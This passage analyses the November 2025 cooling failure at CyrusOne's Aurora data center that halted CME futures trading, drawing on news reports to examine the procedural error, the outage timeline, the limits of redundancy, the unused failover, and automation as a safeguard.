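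The problem began on November 26, the day before Thanksgiving, when staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather operating mode. They did not follow the protocol, according to a confidential report that Bloomberg reviewed and Carrier Management (2025) describes. CyrusOne said in a statement quoted in Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) that the workers had not followed standard procedures for draining the towers before freezing temperatures, which overloaded the cooling system. CME said the first attempts to fix the problem made it worse and eventually caused several chillers to fail.

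CyrusOne first told its clients about the problems at 4:19 a.m. Central time on November 27, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced at 8:41 p.m., more than 16 hours later, that its markets had halted. (The 12 hours in the headline apparently run to the opening of the markets that evening.) *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) reports that temperatures inside the data center rose above 38 °C despite the frigid weather. CyrusOne restarted several chillers at limited capacity and brought in temporary cooling equipment. Stock futures and options fully reopened at 7:30 a.m. Central on November 28, 10 hours and 49 minutes after the halt notice, according to Finance News Network's *CME resumes trading after data-center cooling failure halts global futures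 markets*. CME restored its remaining trading operations by the end of the day.

Spare equipment did not prevent the failure. *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (de Wet, 2025) describes the cooling in its headline as "N+2", which normally means two more units than the load requires. A proof that allowed for two independent chiller failures would not have covered a mistake with the towers that overloaded the whole system. The cold air outside did not help either, although CyrusOne advertised that the site could use it for cooling below about −1 °C.

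CME also had a backup data center near New York but chose not to use it, because it expected a short outage based on the information it had. Switching would have been complicated, so waiting was not obviously unreasonable at first. But the decision depended on a repair forecast from a site where repairs were going badly. If CME had agreed in advance to switch after a set time without cooling, such as an hour, and had practiced the switch, a wrong forecast would have done less damage.

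Aurora is poor evidence against learned control, because the roughly 20-year-old site did not automate critical functions. Industry executives blamed outdated technology and the lack of automatic controls that could override human mistakes. Simple automation might have been enough, such as software that blocked changes to the towers' mode until workers had confirmed each step of the procedure. A learned model might have detected unusual temperatures or energy use in the hours before the halt, but once the chillers had failed, it would have had no more cooling available than the staff did.

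CyrusOne has since changed its cold-weather procedures, increased staff training and put more engineers on site, according to Energy Connects. It also installed "additional redundancy to the cooling systems", Insurance Journal (2025) reports. The extra equipment will help most if it can keep working despite another mistake with the towers.
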